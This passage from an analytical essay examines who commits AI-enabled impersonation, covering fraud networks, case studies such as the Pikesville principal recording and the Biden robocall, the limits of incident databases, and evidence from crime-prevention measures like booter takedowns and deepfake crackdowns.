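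Call centres are another established fraud business. The FBI links them to bogus technical support and government impersonation, which drew more than 80,000 complaints in 2025, with losses above $2.9 billion. That December, Indian police arrested six people in a raid on an operation near Delhi that had defrauded more than 600 Americans of $48.7 million. In San Diego, officers arrested members and associates of a network suspected of cheating over 500 people, most or all of them elderly, out of about $40 million. Neither account mentions AI, but both suggest that a fairly small group can reach hundreds of victims by telephone, and such groups could commit even more fraud if software made their calls.

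North Korea's remote workers come closest to a new kind of offender. The FBI says the country's government has reportedly sent thousands of people around the world to get IT jobs at American and other companies under false pretences, to help pay for its weapons programme. Some have also stolen data from their employers. The World Economic Forum describes impostors using AI to write false CVs and pass job interviews, and the FBI has described interviews in which the applicant's lips did not match the voice. Only applicants who pose as a real person, rather than an invented one, fall within AI impersonation.

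An individual worker may never have deceived an employer before, but the state chose and sent him. Cheaper fakes may let the state send people whose accents or faces would once have given them away. That would change the workers' skills and background, but not who runs the scheme or why.

The FBI received 691 employment complaints that mentioned AI in 2025, with almost $13 million in losses. The FBI thinks the usual aim is access to private computer networks, so reported losses are a particularly bad measure of this fraud.

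### More fraud, mostly from the same people

For impersonation motivated by money, the evidence favours an intensity effect. AI has mostly helped people who already made money from deception, and the largest losses trace back to organisations that did not need AI to get started. The biggest barrier for beginners is collecting the money, which has changed much less than the price of a fake.

This conclusion is firmer for successful frauds than for attempts. A teenager who clones a stranger's voice, makes one call, gets scared and stops causes no loss, and the police and forum users will probably never hear of him. There could be many thousands of such people. Strictly, they would count as new offenders, but they would add very little to victims' losses.

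Two developments could bring in more successful beginners even without better fakes. One is cheaper help with moving stolen money. The magazine Outlook Business describes a report by the Financial Action Task Force, the international body that sets standards against money laundering, on fraudsters who hire networks of money mules as a service. If such a service will deal with strangers and charges little, it could let in more newcomers than a free voice clone, as in the worked model. A beginner would still have to find a service that did not keep the money.

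The other is unemployment. Forum members have grown anxious about losing programming work to AI, and Hughes and colleagues suggest that layoffs pushing skilled developers into fraud and cybercrime could be AI's most important effect on crime. The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* repeats the warning. These newcomers would be adults with technical skills and a need for money, unlike the unskilled beginner Weldon described. So far there is evidence that people are worried, but nobody has counted how many developers have turned to crime.

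## Impersonation for grudges, pranks and politics

Someone who fakes a colleague's voice to get him sacked, or a politician's to mislead voters, doesn't have to collect stolen money, the step that stops most beginners in fraud. The earlier model therefore predicts that cheaper impersonation will bring in far more newcomers here. There is also the least evidence here. Researchers have learned about the motives for sexual deepfakes and fraud by reading large public forums, but according to *Generative Propaganda* (2025) there seems to be no comparable community for political fakes. Nobody seems to have surveyed people who clone voices out of spite either. That leaves individual cases, which can at least suggest whether a particular offender could and would have done the same thing without AI.

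### A principal's voice

In early 2024 Dazhon Darien, the athletic director of Pikesville High School near Baltimore, used AI to make a recording in which the principal, Eric Eiswert, seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks. It soon reached an Instagram page with about 370,000 followers, according to The Banner, a local news site, and people threatened Eiswert with violence. Eiswert said from the start that the recording was an AI fake and that Darien had probably made it, according to WMAR's *Man sentenced for framing school principal with AI, federal trial still pending*. Police took more than three months to arrest Darien.

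Darien allegedly searched for AI tools on the school's own internet connection, according to GZERO's *Alleged AI crime rocks Maryland high school*. That does not suggest he was an expert. Newsday reported that the original charges included theft, stalking and retaliating against a witness, so the motive was probably a dispute at work. Darien never had to explain himself at a trial, because in 2025 he entered an Alford plea to one misdemeanour. The plea let him acknowledge the evidence without admitting guilt, and he received four months in jail.

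Without AI, he would have needed a mimic good enough to fool people who heard Eiswert speak every day. Forging an email would have been easier, and scruples would not have stopped him, since The Banner found at least 29 false claims on four of his job applications. He would probably have tried something, but a forged email might well have done less damage than a voice people thought they recognised.

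Darien may have been new to impersonation, but he was not one of Clarke's generally law-abiding people. He later admitted in federal court to sexually exploiting at least five boys, and he had told one of them that he was a high school principal. Gottfredson and Hirschi's theory, which predicts that offenders will have a history of other misconduct, fits him better. However, police often search the phones and accounts of people they arrest, but not those of people who are never caught, so some newcomers with clean records may look law-abiding only because nobody has searched theirs.

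### A stalker's chatbots

James Florence, an IT professional in Massachusetts, had been harassing women for years before he used a chatbot. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Massachusetts reported in *Serial Cyberstalker Who Terrorized Women for 16 Years Sentenced to Nine Years* that he began as early as 2008 and targeted more than a dozen women he knew. He altered photographs of them to make them look naked, ran accounts in their names and published their addresses. Boston 25 News reported that he had met one woman through a mutual friend and gone to parties at her home before he started harassing her in late 2017.

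A man programmed at least three chatbots to have sexual conversations with strangers under one victim's name and tell them how to find her. 404 Media's *Stalker Allegedly Created AI Chatbot on NSFW Platform to Dox and Harass* describes a chatbot modeled on a professor that could give out her real address and add "Why don't you come over?" People who visit a site for AI sex bots know they are talking to a program, so the harm came from revealing the real address, as in doxxing.

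Florence did much the same to another victim without a chatbot. He invented an online persona for her, with made-up sexual preferences, and posted her home address with an invitation to strangers. The chatbots mainly saved him from answering strangers himself, which is an intensity effect in one offender. Prosecutors reported no explanation from him. Police found underwear he had stolen from his victims, so his motives were probably sexual as well as malicious, and his case belongs partly with the sexual deepfakes.

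### Two politicians

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. Prosecutors alleged that it discouraged them from voting. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted organising the calls. He had paid a magician $150 to make the recording, according to Ramer (2024). Fortune (2024) reported that the calls displayed the phone number of Kathy Sullivan, who was helping to run Biden's write-in campaign.

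Kramer said he had meant to alert people to the dangers of AI, not to influence the primary. If that is true, AI was the reason for the calls as well as the source of the voice. If he was actually trying to keep voters at home, he could have used a human impressionist. His explanation is harder to believe because he gave it only after he had been publicly identified. The use of Sullivan's number also fits a trick better than a warning, though a demonstration would have had to be convincing too.

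In June 2025, a jury acquitted the consultant behind the fake Biden robocalls of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate (Ramer, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*). The acquittal does not settle his motive. The Federal Communications Commission had already fined him $6 million (New Hampshire Public Radio, *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*, 2025).

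The scheme was probably possible because Kramer knew how to get a message to thousands of homes, not because of the voice. The League of Women Voters lists three companies that voters' advocates sued along with him for distributing the message. Somebody with the same $150 recording but no such contacts could only have posted it online and hoped it would spread.

The other well-known case has no known offender. In mid-June 2025 somebody opened an account on the messaging app Signal in the name of Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State. The impostor contacted three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress, and left voicemails for at least two of them, according to a State Department cable described in CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows*. According to the cable, the impostor probably wanted access to information or accounts, which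 is a sensible guess. CyberScoop's *FBI says 'ongoing' deepfake impersonation of U.S. gov officials* reports that such impersonation of US officials goes back to 2023 and has included ordinary scams and attempts to get sensitive information.

An official quoted in *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio* (Lee, 2025) called the hoaxes unsuccessful and "not very sophisticated", which could describe the work of a prankster, a fraudster or a careless spy. Rubio's voice was easy to copy because he often speaks in public, but an impostor also needs a way to reach foreign ministers. In an earlier case, someone impersonating Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, seemed to have obtained the contacts in her phone.

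The cable also described a separate, Russia-linked campaign in which the impostor posed as a fictitious State Department official. Professional spies can evidently do this kind of work without copying anyone's voice, but that does not mean that whoever copied Rubio's voice was a newcomer.

### Pupils and their teachers

In 2024 pupils at Great Valley Middle School, near Philadelphia, made at least 22 TikTok accounts in their teachers' names and posted lewd and offensive messages on some of them, according to Michigan Public (2024). Axios' *TikTok scandal engulfs middle school in Philadelphia suburb* (2024) reported that they took real photographs from the teachers' own profiles. None of this needed AI, so the accounts fall outside AI impersonation as defined here, but they show that children of about 13 could already impersonate adults easily, with little skill or money.

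Fear of punishment did not deter pupils much either. The school suspended several of them, but The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Why can't school leaders stop Malvern kids from making fake teacher TikTok* (2024) explains that the school's powers were limited, partly because much of the activity took place outside school. More accounts appeared that summer. Some teachers told reporters they were now wary of telling pupils off in case they became the next target, so these teachers, at least, saw the accounts as a means of revenge.

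By 2026 pupils were using AI to fake what school staff said and did. Futurism, summarising an investigation by *WIRED*, describes "slander pages" on which teenagers post AI videos mocking their school's staff. One video labelled a teacher a "predator", and some posts have more than 100,000 likes. In Schools Week's *Quarter of teachers report pupils use AI to generate sexual images*, a British teacher describes a fake video of himself at a wedding, with a caption suggesting an improper interest in sixth-form girls. He said it came from an anonymous TikTok account that took requests from pupils and reappeared under a new name whenever teachers found it.

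The request account resembles the market for swatting, except that nobody seems to have paid. One pupil, or a few, made the videos, and others chose whom to humiliate. Most of those involved may never have used an AI tool. Pupils have always spread rumours about teachers, but the videos were more entertaining and reached a much larger audience, which is perhaps why so many joined in.

Adults may be joining in too. NASUWT, a British teachers' union, says that parents as well as pupils secretly film teachers, and that some of the recordings are then altered with AI to damage the teachers. The union gave no figures and was campaigning for stronger policies. A parent with a grudge against a teacher would be a different kind of newcomer from a bored pupil, and would have more to lose.

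The Schools Week article also reports a poll on AI-made sexual images in which 12% of secondary teachers said pupils at their school had targeted a member of staff. A single account could lead every teacher in a school to answer yes, so the figure does not measure the share of teachers who were victims or the share of pupils who made such images.

### A stranger on the sofa

In autumn 2025, teenagers sent their parents AI-made pictures of a dishevelled man inside the family home, then recorded the panic and posted it for likes (Najib, 2025, *Police departments issue warnings on AI 'homeless man' prank*). Some parents rang the emergency services. Police in Round Rock, Texas, received two such calls in early October, according to Police1, a news site for police officers. Daily Tidings' *Oregon Sheriff Warns Teens After AI 'Homeless Man' TikTok Prank* reported that deputies in one Oregon county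 answered several more.

The man in the pictures was usually not a specific real person, so these fakes also fall outside the definition of AI impersonation. The results could still resemble a swatting, because armed officers might arrive expecting a burglar. Unlike a swatter who uses a synthetic voice, though, the teenagers did not have to deceive a dispatcher. They only had to convince a parent, who then called the police in good faith.

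Before AI, the same prank would have taken some photo-editing skill or a friend willing to dress up. A few determined pranksters could have managed that, but it's hard to believe many would have. The teenagers were copying a trend that relied on AI pictures. Of all these cases, this one is the best evidence that a tool brought in people who would otherwise have done nothing. It also fits Wikström's account, since a teenager who has watched dozens of others play the trick is likely to see it as an option. The teenagers' motives, attention and a laugh at their parents' expense, were not new.

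Many of the pranksters probably didn't know they might be committing an offence. The Oregon sheriff warned that the prank could count as initiating a false report, and another police force felt it had to state that the behaviour was "a crime", as Tangermann reported. These pranksters resemble Cornish and Clarke's mundane offenders, who are basically law-abiding and have an excuse ready.

The table sets out how far each case depended on AI.

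| Case | Offender's tie to the target | Skill and cost | Stated or likely motive | Without AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Principal's voice, 2024 | Subordinate | No sign of special skill; cost unreported | Probably a dispute at work | Probably another, weaker method |
| Biden call, 2024 | None known | Political contacts; $150 for the voice | Said to be a warning about AI | Possible with a mimic; unlikely if his explanation is true |
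| Chatbots of a professor, to 2024 | Acquaintance | IT professional; his own time | None stated; apparently sexual and malicious | He was already doing it |
| Rubio messages, 2025 | Unknown | Unknown, beyond knowing how to reach ministers | Probably access to information | Possible by text message alone |
| Teachers, 2024–26 | Pupils | Almost none | Amusement, perhaps revenge | They were already doing it, with real photographs |
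| Intruder prank, 2025 | Sons and daughters | Almost none | Attention | Seldom, if ever |

The cases of the teachers and the intruder took the least skill and involved the most people, as the model predicts. But it predicts the same for harmless uses of a tool that takes little skill, and some of these offenders barely broke the law.

### How incident databases collect their cases

Several public databases record cases like these, but none seems to count them by type of offender. The AI Incident Database, one of the largest, relies on news reports that anyone can submit and editors review. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed the 962 incidents the database held in March 2025 and found that a handful of people, mostly current or former editors, had each submitted hundreds of reports, while most submitters had sent only one. Almost all the reports were in English.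 One prolific submitter described ending the search for reports on an incident when new articles added nothing interesting or time ran out.

Each entry lists the developer of the AI system, whoever deployed it, and the people harmed. In about 90 incidents (9.4%), neither the developer nor the deployer was known, and 80% of those involved deepfakes. The entries also have no standard place for an offender's age, previous offences or relationship to the victim. Someone could find these details in the underlying articles for a case like Darien's, because police caught him, but not for cases where the offender is unknown.

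The Political Deepfakes Incidents Database comes closer because it records the name, type and location of whoever shared a fake, when these are available, according to *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research* (2024). But the person who shared a fake may not have made it, so an entry for the Pikesville recording might have named the Instagram page that shared it instead of the person who made it. The database also began with images and videos in the United States and left audio for later, so it would have missed the Biden call, the best-known American political fake of 2024.

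The OECD's monitor gathers news articles and labels each one as an incident, where harm occurred, or a hazard, where it might have. The labels are inconsistent. The OECD's *AI-Generated Prank Images Cause Police Response and Public Resource Waste in China* (2025) labels one article about the intruder prank an incident because police wasted time on it, and another a hazard, although the picture in that case also led to a police response.

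*The Deepfakes We Missed* (2026) combined five kinds of public source on harm from deepfakes, including the AI Incident Database and the FBI's complaint figures. Its evidence about the offenders in South Korea's school cases is the ages of identified suspects, and a database of news articles can only repeat those ages.

### Why cases cannot give rates

The number of recorded incidents is a poor guide even to how many occurred. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* using self-driving cars, because companies that test them in California must report every collision. Between January 2019 and February 2025, the AI Incident Database recorded up to 4 self-driving car incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions a month. The correlation between the two monthly counts was only 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

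No similar check exists for impersonation, because nobody has to report a deepfake. The database held 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025, nearly all of them from 2023 onwards. Abraham and colleagues adjusted these counts for public interest, measured by Google searches, and for the spread of the tools, measured by the number of programmers who had bookmarked eight pieces of deepfake software. They concluded that the risk rose in March 2022 and stayed higher. The adjustment for searches is sensible, but programmers' bookmarks are a poor measure of how many teenagers use a deepfake app.

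News reports can also seem to confirm one another when they share a source. In early 2026 a blog post for the AI Incident Database said that deepfake fraud was "now a default business model". Four days later *The Guardian* reported that a "study" had found such fraud on an industrial scale. Abraham and colleagues, some of whom work with the database, cite this as a warning. A reader who saw both might count two sources instead of one, and the newspaper article could itself be added to the database.

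Newspapers are also more likely to cover an offence while it is new. The Great Valley accounts drew national attention partly because *The New York Times* called them the first known group attack of their kind by American middle schoolers on their teachers. If newspapers covered one case in ten while an offence was new and one in a thousand once it was common, a rise from 100 cases to 10,000 would leave the number of stories at ten.

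A cheap fake that fools nobody seldom makes the news. A parent who laughs at the picture of the intruder doesn't ring the police, and a colleague who recognises a clumsy voice clone may delete it. The Rubio messages fooled nobody, as far as officials knew, but they made headlines because of whom they imitated. A fake that everyone keeps believing is never recorded as a fake. If Eiswert had not persuaded anyone that the recording was false, his case would have been recorded as one of a racist principal.

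Most recorded cases involve fakes that were good enough to cause trouble but were exposed because they were flawed or prominent. Their makers may be more skilled, or more careless, than the average offender. In *Behind the Deepfake* (2024), a survey of the British public, 8% of respondents said they had created a deepfake. That would be more than four million adults, most of whom were probably only amusing themselves. If one in a thousand of them meant to deceive somebody, there would be over 4,000 such people in Britain alone. The AI Incident Database recorded 296 deepfake incidents worldwide in eight and a half years.

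## Whether making impersonation harder reduces the number of offenders

Incident databases cannot show how many people took up impersonation because it became easier. Another approach is to look at what happens when it becomes harder again. If an easy tool drew people in, restricting it should make some of them stop. If they all continue by a harder method, difficulty was not what had kept them out before. If they switch to another tool that is just as easy, the restriction has not made impersonation harder, so it does not test the effect.

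A fall in the number of offenders after impersonation becomes harder is more informative than no change, because people remember what they learned when it was easier. Someone who has made a fake with an app knows that it can be done, may have found other software since, and may have persuaded himself that it does no harm. He might carry on after the app disappears even though he would never have started without it. Another limitation is that most studies count offences rather than offenders.

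### Gas, steering locks and fake coins

The most striking evidence in Clarke's review is the 35% fall in suicides in England and Wales between 1958 and 1977. During those years gas suppliers, to save money, switched from gas made from coal to gas made from oil, and then to natural gas from the North Sea, which contains no carbon monoxide. Domestic gas accounted for half of all suicides at the start and almost none at the end, and the decline followed the fall in carbon monoxide year by year. Clarke and his colleague Pat Mayhew found little switching to other methods, presumably because people found them more difficult, painful or distasteful.

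The figures are consistent with some people switching to other methods. If gas accounted for 50 of every 100 suicides at the start and hardly any at the end, but the total fell by only 35, suicides by other methods must have risen by about 15. Even if all 15 were people who would otherwise have used gas, that is only three in ten of the original 50. Because each suicide is one person, this is one of the few cases in which counting acts also counts people.

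Steering locks had different effects in two countries. In Britain, all new cars sold from 1971 had them, and thieves turned to older cars. Germany required them in every car, old or new, and car theft fell immediately and stayed down. Clarke recalls that both sides of the argument about displacement claimed this result as support. The obvious difference is that British thieves still had millions of easy cars to choose from. Similarly, when one voice-cloning company checks consent and its competitors don't, customers who want to clone a voice without consent can switch to a competitor.

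Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention. As Clarke summarises their results, 68 of the studies found no displacement, and in the rest displacement never cancelled out the whole reduction in crime. In 39 studies crime also fell outside the places or targets the scheme covered, perhaps because offenders overestimated its reach.

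This is good evidence against the view that blocked offenders always go elsewhere. But most research on displacement has been about crime moving from one place to another, which is easier to detect than a change of method. With AI, a change of method is the main worry, since a person who loses one app can easily look for another.

A case from the London Underground does involve a change of method. Ticket machines accepted fake 50p coins that any schoolboy could make, and at the peak the Underground was collecting almost 95,000 of them a month. After engineers modified the machines, fake £1 coins began to appear, and officials feared that the problem had only moved. But Felson and Clarke report that the £1 fakes needed metalworking skill and equipment, turned up at stations that the 50p fakes had not affected, and never reached 3,500 a month, less than 4% of the earlier peak. If different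 people were using the £1 fakes, as Felson and Clarke believe, nearly all the schoolboys stopped using fake coins in the machines.

Felson and Clarke say that, in general, offenders switch to other crimes when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. A shoplifter who faces better security at his usual supermarket will probably not start robbing pensioners. They argue that even professional bank robbers may settle for a lower income when robbery becomes harder, as other people do when their work pays less.

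### Whether the lesson extends to anger and spite

Many criminologists doubt that situational crime prevention works for every kind of crime. In *Situational Crime Prevention and its Discontents*, Hayward (2007) accepts that it has reduced offences such as shoplifting and theft from vehicles. He argues that it offers much less protection against "expressive" crimes, which people commit more for the feeling than for any gain, such as drunken assault, gang violence and hoax calls to the emergency services. He cites an experiment on alcohol and anger whose author concluded that rational choice theory might explain only "cool-headed" behaviour.

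If Hayward is right, a barrier would deter some fraudsters but few of the former husbands and bored teenagers, the newcomers that cheap fakes seem most likely to bring in. Farrell (2010), in a reply also called *Situational Crime Prevention and Its Discontents*, argued that situational prevention applies in many ways to expressive crimes too. The gas figures support him, because suicide is among the least calculated of acts and removing one method still saved many lives.

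The comparison is limited because a suicidal crisis may pass while the means are out of reach, whereas James Florence harassed women for 16 years and had time to find another method. A barrier that only causes delay should work best on impulsive offenders and people who are just curious.

The gas industry could change the supply to every kitchen, and households could not make the old gas themselves. Software is harder to withdraw because people can copy it. A restriction on one AI service is therefore more like the British steering locks than the German ones, unless the alternatives are much harder to use.

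### Cloned phones

Mobile phone cloning is more like AI impersonation, because the network identified a cloned phone as a paying customer's. In 1990s America, criminals used scanners to capture the identifying numbers that phones broadcast and programmed them into other phones, which could then make free calls. *Controlling Cell Phone Fraud in the US* (Clarke, Kemper and Wyckoff, 2001) reports that by 1995 this and a related fraud were costing the industry about $800 million a year. Technical countermeasures had virtually eliminated both frauds by the end of the decade, with little sign that offenders had moved to other kinds of phone fraud.

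The obvious alternative was to open an account in somebody else's name, which means impersonating a person instead of a phone. People in the industry thought criminals were doing this. Gregson (1997), in *Subscription Fraud Comes Full Circle in Crime Game*, called it the "successor to cloning" and quoted a fraud manager at BellSouth Cellular who said "we're back with it again". She explained that criminals had used false accounts before they found cloning easier.

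Industry figures suggest that any switch from cloning to false accounts was small. A trade publication, RCR Wireless (1999), reported that total fraud losses fell from more than $800 million in 1996 to about $150 million in 1998, with the 1998 losses split evenly between false accounts and technical fraud. If the whole $800 million came from cloning, cloning losses fell by about $725 million. Even if former cloners opened every false account in 1998, switching replaced only $75 million of that, or about a tenth. The industry later estimated that false accounts cost it more than $150 million a year, which would raise the share to about a fifth.

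These figures measure money, so we can't tell from them how many cloners gave up crime, and some may have carried on but stolen less. Carriers were also making false accounts harder to open, for example by asking new customers for photo ID. Felson and Clarke describe a similar result in Sweden, where new identification procedures greatly reduced cheque fraud and researchers found no increase in the crimes they thought might replace it.

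Every cloned phone had to connect to a network that the phone companies controlled, an advantage that few defenders against AI impersonation have. Fraudsters who use cloned voices also depend on a network, the banking system, so checking payments may reduce this fraud more than checking voices. Someone who makes a sexual deepfake on his own computer and shows it to a friend on the screen doesn't need any company's permission.

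### Obscene calls and the loss of anonymity

Obscene phone calls are among the most expressive crimes, and anonymity used to protect callers almost completely. Americans reported 52,334 abusive calls to the Bell telephone system in October 1967, and only 78 led to convictions. In the late 1980s, New Jersey Bell began offering Caller ID, which displays the number of an incoming call, and Call Trace, which records the number for the authorities.

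Clarke (1990), in *Deterring Obscene Phone Callers*, compared 57 telephone exchange areas that had the new services with 155 that did not. Between the summers of 1988 and 1989, the number of cases handled by the company's Annoyance Call Bureau fell by at least 25% in the areas with the services and by about 4% elsewhere. Cases did not rise in the other areas, so callers had apparently not started targeting people there.

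Clarke cautioned that only about 15% of the complaints he sampled concerned obscene calls, and that many of the rest came from people whose phone rang and went dead when they answered. He also noted that some customers with the new services may have warned the caller themselves instead of complaining to the company, so the calls could have continued as before. Only a survey of customers could have shown whether they did.

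An earlier trial in one New Jersey county is harder to interpret. Fewer than 1% of customers there subscribed to Caller ID in the first six months, yet the bureau's use of its old call-tracing device fell by a third. If callers were making fewer calls, they must have greatly overestimated their chance of reaching someone with Caller ID. Clarke compared this with the introduction of the breathalyser in Britain, where drunken driving fell sharply at first. The effect soon faded, presumably as drivers learned how unlikely the police were to catch them.

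A voice-cloning company that keeps a record of who made each clone also removes some anonymity. The New Jersey figures suggest that this could deter people even if the police seldom used the records, though the breathalyser example suggests that it would stop deterring them if the police never used the records at all.

### Closing the services that sell attacks

The best modern evidence comes from booters, services that launch denial-of-service attacks for their users. Like AI tools, they need no skill to use. Police have closed many of them, so researchers can compare the number of attacks before and after the closures.

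The table gives the main results. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues) studied the three earlier actions, using five years of attack records and allowing for seasonal changes. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied the two later ones.

| Action | Effect on attacks | How long it lasted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A hacking forum closes its section for booters, October 2016 | Down by about 30% | 13 weeks |
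| British police buy search adverts warning that attacks are illegal, December 2017 to June 2018 | Growth stops in Britain but continues in the United States | Until about August 2018 |
| The FBI seizes 15 web addresses and announces three arrests, December 2018 | Down by about a third | At least 10 weeks |
| Police seize 49 addresses, December 2022 | Down by 20–40% | About six weeks |
| Police seize 13 more addresses, May 2023 | No clear effect | – |

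*DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) examined the December 2018 operation using traffic from a major internet exchange and two internet providers. It too found only a temporary fall, and one service quickly resumed at a new address. Services later became even harder to keep offline. Of the 48 that police closed in December 2022, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 closed the following May came back, typically within two days.

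The December 2022 figure may also exaggerate the effect of the seizures. Attacks often dip around Christmas, and two of the four datasets that Vu and colleagues used show a significant fall in December 2021, when there was no operation on this scale.

The revived sites attracted 80–90% fewer visits than the originals, even though their new addresses were mostly close copies of the old ones. Attacks recovered within six weeks, which looks like nearly complete displacement, but the drop in visits suggests that most of the visitors did not come back to these sites.

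Both could be true if a few customers bought most of the attacks. Suppose 900 people each buy one attack a month and 100 each buy 50. If all 900 occasional buyers left, the number of offenders would fall by 90% and the number of attacks by only 15%. Vu and colleagues found some support for this. Visits to the revived sites fell by 70% after the second round of seizures but recovered within two weeks, which they interpret as a sign of a smaller and more committed group of users.

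Vu and colleagues suggest that brand-new services may instead have picked up the missing customers, or that customers may have changed their methods. The two largest services, which reported more than half of all attacks, survived both rounds, so anyone who knew about them still had an easy option. Researchers can identify visitors only by internet address, so their counts of people are rough. A quarter of the addresses that reached the seized sites were recorded at more than one of them, which shows that some customers already knew of alternatives. The people behind the other three-quarters may have known of only one.

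Evidence about payments is more direct. PayPal had been closing accounts connected with booters, and operators switched to Bitcoin. Collier and colleagues cite a study of one large service where only 11% of the customers who had paid by PayPal later paid in Bitcoin. Some of the rest may have found a rival that still took ordinary payments. But Bitcoin is not very hard to buy, so the result suggests that a fairly small inconvenience drove most of these customers away from the service.

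The British adverts told people in Britain who searched for a booter that the attacks were a crime, but did not make attacks harder. Many users wrongly believe that they are not breaking the law, so the adverts removed an excuse just as people were looking for a service. The adverts cost only a few thousand pounds. Collier and colleagues measured attacks on British targets, assuming that most attackers choose victims in their own country, which is plausible for quarrels between gamers. The benefit ended soon after the adverts did, perhaps because new people who had never seen them kept arriving.

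Seizures also led some sellers to reconsider the business. In the chat channels of services that never returned, one operator called the income risky and unsustainable, another tried to sell the source code, and a third advertised for small programming jobs. Vu and colleagues suggest that seizures may drive out mainly the people least committed to the business, which would explain why the second round had so little effect.

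### Restrictions on AI tools and websites

The same distinction between occasional and committed users should apply to AI impersonation, but there is much less evidence for it. The best opportunity to test it was probably the early 2026 episode involving Grok, X's image generator. Hughes and colleagues say Grok was promoted as having very few restrictions on sexualised content, and the pictures people made with it led to calls to ban X.

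Hughes and colleagues separate the harm a tool can do "out of the box" from harm that takes skilled adaptation. Restrictions should work best on tools that need no adaptation. Someone who typed a request into a website he already visited every day has learned almost nothing he could use elsewhere. If the site starts blocking such requests, he has to find an undressing app, decide whether to trust it and perhaps pay, and he may not care enough to bother.

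Testing this would require counting the accounts that asked for such images and those that kept trying after a refusal, not just the images made before and after a restriction. X could count these accounts, but it could not see how many of the people who stopped asking had switched to another company's app. Only a survey could show that.

Fear of arrest is unlikely to have deterred many Grok users. IBTimes UK's *The Law Caught Up With AI Deepfakes* (2026), an article by an outside contributor, reports that several British investigations into Grok images stalled because police could not identify suspects, obtain information from X or pursue people overseas. A company that runs such a tool can refuse requests from all its users at once, without having to find each one as police do.

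### The closure of MrDeepFakes

When MrDeepFakes closed in 2025, its members lost a video library, a group of sellers and a place to get help, but they still had the software on their computers. Members had already looked for ways around Google's ban on using its cloud service, and the keenest probably found a way around the closure too.

The closest precedent is the closure of the booter section on the hacking forum in 2016. According to Collier and colleagues, a replacement forum opened a few months later and had attracted almost 800 members and over 7,000 posts by the time it closed in April 2018. Several later forums reused its name, but none caught on. A community can therefore move, but it may lose people each time, including the experienced members who help beginners.

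Most of the buyers, however, had made only one public request, and the closure would hardly have been a barrier to someone who could now use an app instead. To find out where MrDeepFakes users went, researchers would have to follow the makers and the buyers separately, since a count of traffic to similar sites would miss anyone who had started making their own pictures at home.

### Who gives up and who carries on

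Hughes and colleagues found encouraging signs that the safeguards on commercial AI models are limiting new kinds of harm, and beginners on the forums they studied struggled to get round them. But the researchers also describe communities that retrain image generators for particular purposes on ordinary home computers. A company that can refuse requests to its own service still can't take back a model that people have downloaded.

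Making impersonation harder should therefore deter many people who would offend once or twice but few who offend often. In the earlier model, doubling the cost of a fake from $50 to $100 drove out everyone motivated by curiosity and hardly anyone motivated by money. If the remaining offenders are prolific, the total number of fakes may barely change, and a police force or newspaper that counts fakes will conclude that the restriction failed.

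If making impersonation harder stopped only the occasional offenders, it would often still spare many people from sexual deepfakes. An enthusiast who makes a thousand pictures may make them all of the same few actresses, whereas a thousand pupils who each make one picture may have nearly a thousand victims between them, most of whom have to sit in class with the person responsible.

Restrictions that deter casual offenders may also make the committed ones more harmful. Someone who moves from a commercial app to a model on his own computer no longer faces any safeguards, and no company has a record of what he makes. I still expect the restrictions to be worthwhile in most cases, because few people seem willing to make that switch, but nobody has measured how many do.

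### The Korean crackdown

South Korea's crackdown in August 2024 was meant to make it riskier, rather than harder, to create sexual deepfakes. According to The Korea Times' *Police apprehend 506 suspects over deepfake sex crimes this year*, reports fell from 17.57 a day in the week of 7–13 September to 2.86 a day between 18 and 25 October. On the face of it, the threat of arrest cut the offence by 84% in about six weeks.

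However, September is a misleading starting point because reports peaked that month, after the crackdown had begun. The Asia Business Daily's *4 out of 5 Suspects in 'Deepfake Sexual Crime' Are Teenagers* gives an average of 1.85 reports a day before the crackdown and 6.98 a day after it began. The October figure was still about 55% above the rate before the crackdown.

A burst of publicity can produce this pattern without any change in offending. Pupils who had kept quiet about an old picture came forward in September, which left fewer old cases to report later. Some offenders probably did stop, since the arrests were in the news and many suspects were still at school, where word spreads quickly, but the number of reports alone can't show how many.

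There are several reasons to doubt that the deterrent effect would last. The police planned to continue the crackdown only until the end of March 2025. Of the 506 suspects they had caught by October, 15% were children too young to be criminally liable under Korean law. Pupils who were in primary school in 2024 will not remember the arrests, much as new gamers in Britain had never seen the adverts about booters.

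### Bans on undressing apps

Governments have also begun to ban the tools themselves. The European Union's ban on AI apps that undress people in photographs began to apply on 2 December 2026, too recently to have produced any evidence. It should reduce casual use most, by making the apps harder to come across, but it will make no difference to someone who already has a model on his own computer. If Clarke is right about regular exposure, showing teenagers fewer adverts for the apps could matter more than the penalties.

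Police figures will be a poor guide to whether the ban works, because a new law also gives victims a reason to report offences and officers a reason to record them. Researchers would need to ask people inside and outside the EU, including under-18s, the same survey question about the past twelve months. Because the ban has only just begun, a survey in early 2027 could still cover a year in which the apps were almost entirely legal.
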